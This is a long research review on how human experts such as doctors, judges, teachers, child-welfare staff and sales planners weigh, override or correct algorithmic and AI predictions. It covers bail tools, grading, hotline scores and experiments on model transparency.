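Doctors seem to underuse AI advice in this way. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians judged each case before and after seeing a diagnostic result, which the researchers presented either as an AI prediction or as a routine urine dipstick test. The two were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI. About a third largely ignored it. Those physicians worked in clinics that used less technology, but they practised and prescribed much like the others.

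This is not quite algorithm aversion as defined above, because a dipstick is not a person. The physicians may have preferred a tool they knew. Still, their reluctance can't have come from lower accuracy, because the researchers held accuracy constant.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as if they were independent evidence. Huang and colleagues found that physicians made a related mistake when they saw the AI's result together with a second result that added no new information. So experts would need to know how much of an AI's evidence they already have, as well as give its predictions more weight.

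### Seeing the model and being able to change it

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were considerably more likely to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, and performed better as a result, according to the abstract reprinted in National Affairs' *You make the call*. The size of the adjustment they were allowed to make hardly mattered. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more tolerant of errors.

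These participants had no information about how the algorithm worked. If they distrusted it for that reason, showing them how it worked might have done as much as giving them control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 280 people, who predicted how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. They saw six facts, such as the temperature and the time of day, and earned more for smaller errors. They knew that demand averaged 190 bikes and that the model was off by 80 on average.

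The model was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

predicted rentals = baseline + *f*₁(temperature) + *f*₂(time of day) + … + *f*₆(weather).

Each *f* is a curve or a set of bars that a person can look at on its own. About half the participants saw all six, and the others saw none. The researchers also varied what people could do with a forecast. One group chose whether to use the model but could not change its forecasts. A second group also chose whether to use the model, and those who did could change each forecast by up to 50 bikes. A third group saw every forecast without having to choose, and could change it freely.

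| Permitted change | Chose the model | Average error, model's workings shown | Average error, workings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 73.9% | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Any | no choice offered | 96.6 | 102.7 |

The option to adjust raised the share of people who chose the model by almost 23 percentage points. Transparency raised it from 60.2% to 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 180 people made the choice, so the estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. Errors were somewhat lower in all three groups that saw the curves, but not significantly so. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy of that size.

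Bohlen's team tested a fairly limited form of transparency. Participants saw the curves once, before they knew they would have to choose, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. Other research is more encouraging. For example, Bohlen's team cite a 2019 study by Yeomans and colleagues as finding that people were less averse to a model when they understood how it produced its answers. Transparency may well make people a little more willing to use a model, but giving them a small amount of control seems to have a larger effect, which two research teams have now found in different tasks.

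However, people who could change the forecasts freely made them worse on average. Their average error was 100 bikes, compared with about 80 for the model alone. Limiting changes to 50 bikes reduces this harm, but a limit that helps people accept a model may be bad for oversight because it prevents them from fully correcting large errors. If the model predicts 400 rentals and the overseer knows that a storm has closed the scheme, she can only lower the forecast to 350.

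### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Judges and doctors also face consequences when their decisions go wrong. A bail reform in Kentucky shows that a recommendation can change behaviour even when the model behind it stays the same. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The reform added a recommendation that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

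Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses the reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. If judges care only about risk, a recommendation based on a prediction they already have should not change their decisions. If they also worry about blame, a recommendation to release should make them more lenient, because they can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime after release.

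After the state recommended leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants, lenient decisions for them rose by 50% compared with high-risk defendants, for whom it made no such recommendation. Among cases close to the line between moderate and high risk, the rise was about 40%. But the reform also required judges to consider the risk prediction, which some had been ignoring, so that requirement might explain part of the change.

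To estimate how much the recommendation itself affected decisions, Albright examined the cutoff between low and moderate risk. The risk label changes there but the recommendation doesn't, so any jump in decisions at that point shows judges responding to the label. Albright inferred from the jumps before and after the reform that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. New information is unlikely to explain that increase, because judges could easily see that these defendants were low risk without a score.

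The findings fit the theory about blame, but they don't rule out other explanations. For example, judges may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted. The effect also may not last. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), used data on more than a million cases. It found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more defendants, and that they gradually returned to their old habits. Albright's data cover 2011 to 2013, so the 30 to 40% figure applies to the first years of the policy.

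Judges may also follow a recommendation that is wrong. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of sentencing guidelines, in which officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence and judges' sentences shifted in the direction of the mistake.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Experts don't always discount AI advice, even when it is plainly wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which were correct. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where four parts were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one part was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system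 had, then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas et al. estimate that the AI label reduced the correction by 0.30 points, or 22%. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For the lenient mark, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is so imprecise that the AI label could have reduced the correction by 0.6 points or increased it by 0.4.

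The label had a small effect compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected under either label. The proposed mark was always three points off, and the list showed how to work out the correct one, but the average final mark was still between 1.4 and 1.9 points away from the correct mark.

Goulas and colleagues say teachers deferred to harsh AI marks mainly because they believed the AI was competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader only after they had given their own mark, and the paper also reports that they rated the human grader as more able in both versions. Teachers' general attitudes don't explain the deference either. They averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5 when asked how willing they were to let AI grade. Many who added comments worried that an AI would lack information about a student's illness or family circumstances.

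The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. This complicates the finding of Logg's team that professionals discount algorithms, since expertise in a subject does not determine how someone will treat an AI's advice about it.

Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have spoiled correct ones.

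## What happens when experts override a rule

In the 1950s Meehl described a case in which anyone would override a formula. The formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the professor's doctor mentions that his patient has just broken his leg. Psychologists now use the term **broken-leg case** for any case with a decisive fact that the rule does not take into account.

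The broken-leg example makes overriding look easier than it is. A broken leg is easy to verify, and everybody knows how it affects an evening out. A parole officer who senses that a man has changed can't verify the change or know how much it lowers the man's chance of reoffending. Cases that feel exceptional are also much more common than broken legs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in their 1989 review that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so spoil more predictions than they correct.

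Overriding a rule can lower accuracy even when the expert spots every broken-leg case, meaning a case where an unusual fact makes the rule's prediction wrong. Suppose a rule is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its 100 errors are broken-leg cases. The expert spots all ten. But a tenth of the other 990 cases also seem exceptional to her, for reasons unrelated to whether the rule is right. When she overrides those 99, she turns 90 correct predictions into errors and corrects nine wrong ones by chance. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82.9%. She would break even if she overrode only about 12 of those 990 cases.

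So experts need to override the rule much more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The override ratio measures how well they do this, and data from courts, firms and a child-protection hotline give some idea of its value in practice.

### Bail judges and a points score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges had a tool that adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It turns the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommends detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest score.

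The model was transparent. The judges had training in the scoring system, and the report on each defendant listed all the risk factors, so they could work out the detailed scores themselves. The report also contained facts that the tool ignores, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges.

The judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the people the tool would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

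It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped. Simply counting the misconduct of the people each judge released would penalize lenient judges, who may release riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool at the same release rate),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of them get into trouble. If the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores, and 14% of those had got into trouble, then Δ is three percentage points. A judge who accepts the tool's ranking but wants to release more people has a Δ of zero, however often she overrides it. The measure picks up only the overrides that rank people differently.

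The other difficulty is that the tool would release some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues estimate this by comparing judges. The judges work rotating shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, and all the judges see similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those released. They fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released the whole group. Repeating this for a series of risk scores gives the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate.

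By this measure, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Other ways of extending the line gave similar results. So did counting only missed court dates, counting only new arrests, or weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

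The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the override ratio when the tool recommends release. About 13.8% of these defendants would get into trouble if judges released them all. Among those the judges did release, the figure works out at about 14.4%. For every 1,000 such defendants, that gives:

| | Would stay out of trouble | Would get into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 753 | 127 |
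| Judge detains | 109 | 11 |
| Total | 862 | 138 |

The judges overrode 12.6% of the right recommendations and 8% of the wrong ones, so they were about 0.6 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. To improve accuracy, they needed to be more than 6.2 times as likely. The 8% is based on a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so the true ratio could well be higher, but even at the top of the margin of error it is only about 1.6. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova with a similar pattern, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

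Judges also overrode the tool in the opposite direction, releasing people it would detain. About 29% of these people got into trouble, so the overrides improved accuracy if all errors count equally. But at a fixed release rate, releasing a high-scoring person means jailing a low-scoring one, and by the estimate above only about 9% of the jailed low scorers would have got into trouble. The judges did worse than the tool because of swaps like this.

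Judges did only slightly worse when compared with a more complex model. Angelova and colleagues also trained a model made of many decision trees on the same inputs. It lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points and did better than 95% of judges.

### The judges who beat the tool

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool when they overrode it. That share has a standard error of about six points, so it could be close to zero or above 20%. There is stronger evidence that the judges differ in skill. Those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the result as suggestive because 62 judges is a small sample.

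Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a group likely to do worse than the tool and a group with a better chance of beating it, to find out what the better judges did differently. On average, the stronger group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the tool, and the weaker group 3.5 points more. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

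The researchers then trained one model to predict the stronger judges' decisions from the tool's inputs and another to predict the weaker judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The weaker judges did worse than their own model, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, so whatever else they considered mostly added noise. The stronger judges did better than their model. They seem to have used relevant facts that the tool leaves out, which the *C* term in the lens-model equation captures.

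The stronger and weaker judges read the same kind of report, and both usually decided before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The stronger judges therefore had no better information, but they reacted to it differently. The weaker judges were less willing than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicts risk well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct.

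The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants dropped by 5.6 points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants. The drop was mostly among people the tool rated as low risk, whom judges may well have seen as exceptions after such a case, and the misconduct rate did not improve.

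In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on demographics such as race. They were also more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the stronger judges' advantage comes from making defendants less risky, and they may not predict quite as well as their results suggest.

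### Judges with other goals

Sentencing judges have more to weigh than the bail judges, who by law could consider only the risk of misconduct. In the early 2000s Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommended keeping those with low scores out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the score did influence sentences. People who scored just low enough for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who scored just too high. But judges kept only 44% of those with a recommendation out of jail and prison, and 16% of those without one. In a survey of Virginia judges, one likened using the score to going to psychics, and only half said they always or almost always considered it.

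Reoffending did not clearly fall. One possible explanation is that judges overrode the score for reasons unrelated to risk. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from the defendants' records. If judges were correcting the official score's mistakes, the second score should have helped predict which defendants they would treat differently from the recommendation, but it didn't. This is only a partial test, because a judge might notice something in court that is not in any record.

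Age did predict overrides. Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to avoid jail than older defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines. Young people reoffend more, so this leniency works against the score's purpose. But courts have long treated the young as less culpable, and a judge who gives a 19-year-old a second chance may know that he is high risk. If she could see how many points the score adds for his age, she might override it more readily.

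Stevenson and Doleac estimate that always following the score would have raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual rise was four points. The override ratio can't show whether judges were right to limit the increase, because that depends on what sentencing is for.

Judges' discretion also had less defensible effects. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare a Black defendant than a white defendant with the same score.

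Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis of bail decisions within groups defined by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool, so leniency toward the young does not explain the results.

### Exceptions in hiring, probation and medicine

Managers who hire staff also believe they can spot exceptions. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. Angelova and colleagues report that managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. If these managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, their hires should have been at least as good as everyone else's.

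The comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. If a manager made three good exceptions and ten bad ones, the firm would see only the poor average. The managers had read applications and met candidates, but this extra information did not lead to better hires overall.

*Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) examined a questionnaire that sorts offenders into risk levels, which staff can then raise or lower. The levels predicted reoffending less well after staff adjusted them. The adjustments were meant to improve that same prediction, so they are harder to defend as serving some other goal.

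The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of how doctors use guidelines. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not based on measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Doctors have good reason to choose well for their own families, so some of these departures may reflect expertise, but they could also reflect the overconfidence that leads experts to neglect rules.

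### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether experts notice a tool's mistakes. The county's child-maltreatment hotline has a tool that uses hundreds of items of administrative data to score each call's risk from 1 to 20. Staff then decide whether to investigate. The screen labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For more than a year, the fault turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been.

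Staff declined to investigate 34% of all the cases with a mandatory label, and 43% of the cases that had the label by mistake. The 34% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct ones must be lower, and the override ratio is above 1.26. How much above depends on how many labels were wrong:

| Share of labels that were wrong | Override ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.35 | 4 |
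| 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1 |

The overrides brought decisions closer to the correct labels only if about 40% or more of the displayed labels were wrong. That seems unlikely, since most scores on the screen were equal or close to the correct ones. So the staff overrode selectively, but probably not selectively enough on these cases to do better than always following the label.

They did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed suggest they chose well. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff also paid some attention to the tool. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score called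 for a mandatory label, up from 58% of similar cases before.

"Wrong" here means that the tool had miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong, because it may predict harm that never happens, and the study doesn't show whether staff could spot such errors. Miscalculations are easier to catch because staff could hear the caller, look up the original records, which were still correct, and draw on what they had learned from judging cases before the tool existed. When a false zero made the tool miss a family's history of neglect, that history was a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the tool lacked but staff could see on another screen.

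The staff caught these errors even though the tool gave them only a number, with no explanation or list of inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list might have exposed the false zeros. But staff who saw one might also have believed they already had the relevant facts, and not opened the records.

Staff at the same hotline also seem to have reduced racial disparities in its decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared four years of decisions with what the tool alone would have done. The tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, and the staff reduced it to 9%. In interviews, staff said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. The smaller gap matters in itself, because an investigation is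 a serious intrusion and a missed case can leave a child in danger, but it doesn't show that the decisions were more accurate.

### Large and small changes to sales forecasts

Companies often use a computer to forecast demand for each product and then let planners adjust the figure. For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the actual sales from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average.

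Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. A planner who doubles a forecast probably has a solid reason, such as a supermarket promotion that the software doesn't account for, but one who adds 3% may only be tinkering. Planners also improved forecasts much more often when they lowered them than when they raised them, and their upward changes were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues see this as a sign of optimism.

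One remedy for algorithm aversion is to let people adjust a forecast, but only slightly. These findings make that remedy look less attractive, because small changes did harm in these companies and large ones helped. A company might do better to forbid small adjustments and ask for a written reason for large ones.

### A trial in which the score did worse than the judge

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the bail study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which the judge chose between cash bail and release without payment. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in a random half of the cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change how many decisions were wrong.

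The researchers also estimated how the score would have done on its own, though no court let it decide. Where the judge released someone, the outcome is on record. Where the judge set bail and the score recommended the same, the unknown outcome affects both equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. The only missing outcomes that matter are those of the small group for whom the judge set bail but the score recommended release. The researchers calculated the results for the best and worst ways this group could have behaved, which gives a range for the difference between the score and the judge.

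Even with that uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. With new crimes as the outcome, the judge's decisions were clearly better overall if unnecessary bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as releasing someone who reoffends. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better. Llama 3, an open language model now several generations old, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts. All these results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

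An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports how many times the judge followed or rejected each recommendation. The pattern is very similar to the one in the mid-Atlantic city.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention or cash bail | 16% of cases | 35% of cases |
| Overrides of those recommendations | 54% | 48% |
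| Overrides of recommendations to release | 12% | 11% |
| Overrides toward release, per 1,000 cases | 84 | 171 |
| Overrides toward detention or bail, per 1,000 cases | 101 | 74 |

In both places, judges rejected about half of the harsh recommendations and about one in nine of the lenient ones. But Dane County's tool recommended the harsh option much more often than the mid-Atlantic city's, so most overrides in Dane County were toward release. Most defendants commit no new crime, so overrides toward release tend to be right if both kinds of error count equally. In the mid-Atlantic city, a larger share of overrides were toward detention, and most of those were mistakes.

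The two studies also use different tests. The Dane County test gives the judge credit for being more lenient than the score, but Angelova and colleagues remove that advantage by comparing judge and tool at the same release rate. If the tool's cutoff is too harsh, a judge could improve decisions, and so do well on the first test, by releasing at random some of the people the tool would hold. The same judge could do badly on the second test because they had no idea which defendants were safe.

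So the results are compatible. The Dane County score may have ranked defendants better than the judge did but used the wrong cutoff. If so, the court should move the cutoff and doesn't need a person to override the score case by case. The judge may also have been unusually skilled, like the stronger judges in the bail study, or may have learned more about each defendant. Comparing the judge and the score at the same bail rate would help separate these explanations.

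### Information, feedback and shared goals

Good overrides usually depend on a fact that predicts the outcome but isn't in the rule. The hotline staff had the correct records, and a sales planner may know about a promotion. Reading the rule can show experts what it leaves out, but they don't always use this information. The mid-Atlantic tool already counted whether a defendant was on probation or parole, and the judges had the list of factors. But both the stronger and the weaker judges were 13 to 15 points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than one who wasn't but had the same risk score. They seem to have counted the same fact twice, a mistake that a readable model is supposed to prevent.

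When a fact the rule omits is repeatedly useful, the designer can add it. Angelova and colleagues suggest doing this with the facts that the stronger judges used. The rule would then apply those facts to every defendant, including those who come before a weaker judge. Overrides would still be useful for facts too rare or too new to include in the rule.

Feedback probably matters too, though none of these field studies varied it. Sales planners can compare every forecast with actual sales. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but she can never learn that someone she detained would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues propose telling judges regularly about the characteristics of released defendants who got into trouble, so that judges can learn which facts are worth acting on. That would help only with mistaken releases. To help judges learn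 about mistaken detentions, a court would need to show each judge how defendants similar to those she detained behaved when other judges released them.

Even a well-informed expert's overrides will look like errors if she wants something different from what the rule predicts. A planner who would rather have spare stock than empty shelves will raise forecasts too often, and a Virginia judge who thinks young offenders deserve leniency will reject a score that counts their age against them. Sometimes the expert's goal is better, and then it makes sense to change the recommendation. Virginia could have openly recommended leniency for all young defendants instead of relying on each judge to override the score.

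## Whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes

The bail judges could read their points score, and most still did worse than the score would have. But every judge had the same score and the same list of factors, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without seeing how it worked. To find out, researchers have to show some people a model's workings, hide them from others, and include cases that the model gets badly wrong.

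*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Green cites these apartment-price experiments when he argues that transparency does not help overseers.

### The apartment-price experiments

The participants were Americans who did small paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. They estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment: its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, maintenance fee, days on the market, and distances from the subway and a school. Most also saw a price predicted by a linear regression.

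The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. The other four differed in whether the model used two facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and in whether participants could see its coefficients. The two-fact model's coefficients showed that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Participants given a model without its coefficients saw only which facts it used and the price it predicted.

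All four groups saw the same predictions. The researchers gave the eight-fact model the same starting value and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area as the two-fact model, and fitted only the other six coefficients. They then rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and picked ordinary apartments for which the two models agreed. Any differences in the groups' behavior therefore came from how the researchers had presented the model, not from one model being better.

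Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. They then worked through 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, *g* the participant's guess at that prediction and *e* the participant's own estimate, the experiment had three main measures:

- **Simulation**, |*m* − *g*|. A small gap means that the participant understood the model well enough to predict its output.
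- **Following**, |*m* − *e*| on ten ordinary apartments. A small gap is good here, because the model was more accurate than the participants.
- **Correction**, |*m* − *e*| on two odd apartments that the model greatly overpriced. Here a large gap is good.

The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments, which can be compared with an average selling price of about $1.2 million:

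| Model | Error in guessing its prediction | Gap between own estimate and model | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, coefficients shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, coefficients shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

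People who saw the two-fact model's coefficients were much better at guessing its predictions, so a short, visible formula helped them understand it. But they didn't follow it more closely, and their own estimates were no more accurate. All four groups did much better than the people without a model, but worse than if they had copied the model's price every time.

Showing people the model's eight coefficients was worse than showing them none. People who saw them were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed it least and made slightly larger errors. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, but the second experiment showed the same pattern.

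In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact model's coefficients rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who used the eight-fact model, whose workings were hidden. But they didn't act on this extra confidence, and the difference was not significant in the second experiment.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Both odd apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which raised their predicted prices because the models added $350,000 for each bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $700,000 for its second and third bathrooms, although they would leave very little room to live in.

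People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price for the invented apartment than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the coefficients to help people correct this mistake, because someone who knows how much the model adds for each bathroom should realize that the price is absurd.

The results for the real apartment were less clear. The groups' estimates did not differ significantly in how far they were from the model's price, but the estimates of people who saw the coefficients were further from the apartment's actual sale price. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one. A bad prediction probably pulled people's estimates toward it no matter how the researchers presented the model.

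The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were almost the same. Transparency didn't noticeably change how far people departed from good predictions, but it made them worse at correcting a very bad one. That would lower the override ratio, although the override test applies only loosely here because people were adjusting prices rather than accepting or rejecting them.

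### Overload or a persuasive formula

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all 12 apartment prices before they heard about the model. They then saw the model's predictions for the same apartments and revised their estimates. On average, people who saw the two-fact model's coefficients gave its advice about the same weight as people who used the eight-fact model with its coefficients hidden. Another group saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as the group that was told a model had made them.

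This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes on the odd apartments as well as everyone else did. The researchers suggested two reasons for the change. The first was information overload. In the earlier experiments, the coefficients may have drawn attention away from the apartment, but now people had looked at each apartment before they saw any coefficients.

The second was anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. Those who understood the model well guessed that it would give the invented apartment a high price. Those with a hidden model apparently assumed it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower anchor. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate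 instead.

The fourth experiment left out the guessing step to separate the two explanations. All 800 participants had the two-fact model. The two odd apartments were invented, and each had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half of the participants saw a red message next to these apartments saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. The table shows the average estimates from the 2021 version. Lower estimates are better because the model's prices were far too high.

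| Floor area | Warning | Coefficients shown | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | no | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet | yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | no | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates about $110,000 higher for each apartment than people who didn't. No guess was on the screen to anchor them, so anchoring can't fully explain the difference. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one.

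Everyone still relied heavily on the model. It valued each square foot at $1,000, so its price for the smaller apartment was nearly $400,000 lower than for the larger one, and people's estimates fell by about the same amount. They subtracted no more from the model's price for the smaller apartment than for the larger one, even though three bathrooms are much less plausible in 350 square feet.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the coefficients overloaded people and that the warning drew their attention back to the apartment. This is plausible, but two coefficients are not much to read. If overload were the problem, people shown eight coefficients should have been much worse than people shown two at correcting the model's predictions for the odd apartments, but the number made little difference.

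The coefficients may also have made the price look justified. Someone who reads that a bathroom is worth $350,000 has a reason to think that three are worth over a million. A warning would weaken that reason too, so the fourth experiment does not show whether overload or persuasion was responsible. Tracking people's eyes or asking them to think aloud might have helped separate the two, but the researchers did neither.

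A small pilot for the third experiment gives the persuasion account some support. Its participants estimated each price, saw the model and revised their estimate before going on to the next apartment. Among those who saw the two-fact model's coefficients, first estimates moved closer to the model's price, which they had not yet seen. They had probably learned the formula and started to use it. This may help on ordinary cases, but a person who uses the same formula as the model is less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

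### What the apartments leave open

The participants were lay people who received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, regardless of accuracy. An estate agent might have recognised that the third bathroom was odd. All four experiments used linear regression and apartments in one neighbourhood. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the benefit of AI support depends on the task, so the results of these experiments may not apply to bail or medicine.

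The findings about correcting the model's mistakes also rest on three unusual apartments, two of them invented, and the model overpriced all three. A participant who automatically took $200,000 off the model's price for any unusual apartment would therefore seem good at catching mistakes, even though the same habit would make correct predictions wrong. To test whether people can tell when the model is wrong, an experiment would also need unusual apartments that the model prices correctly.

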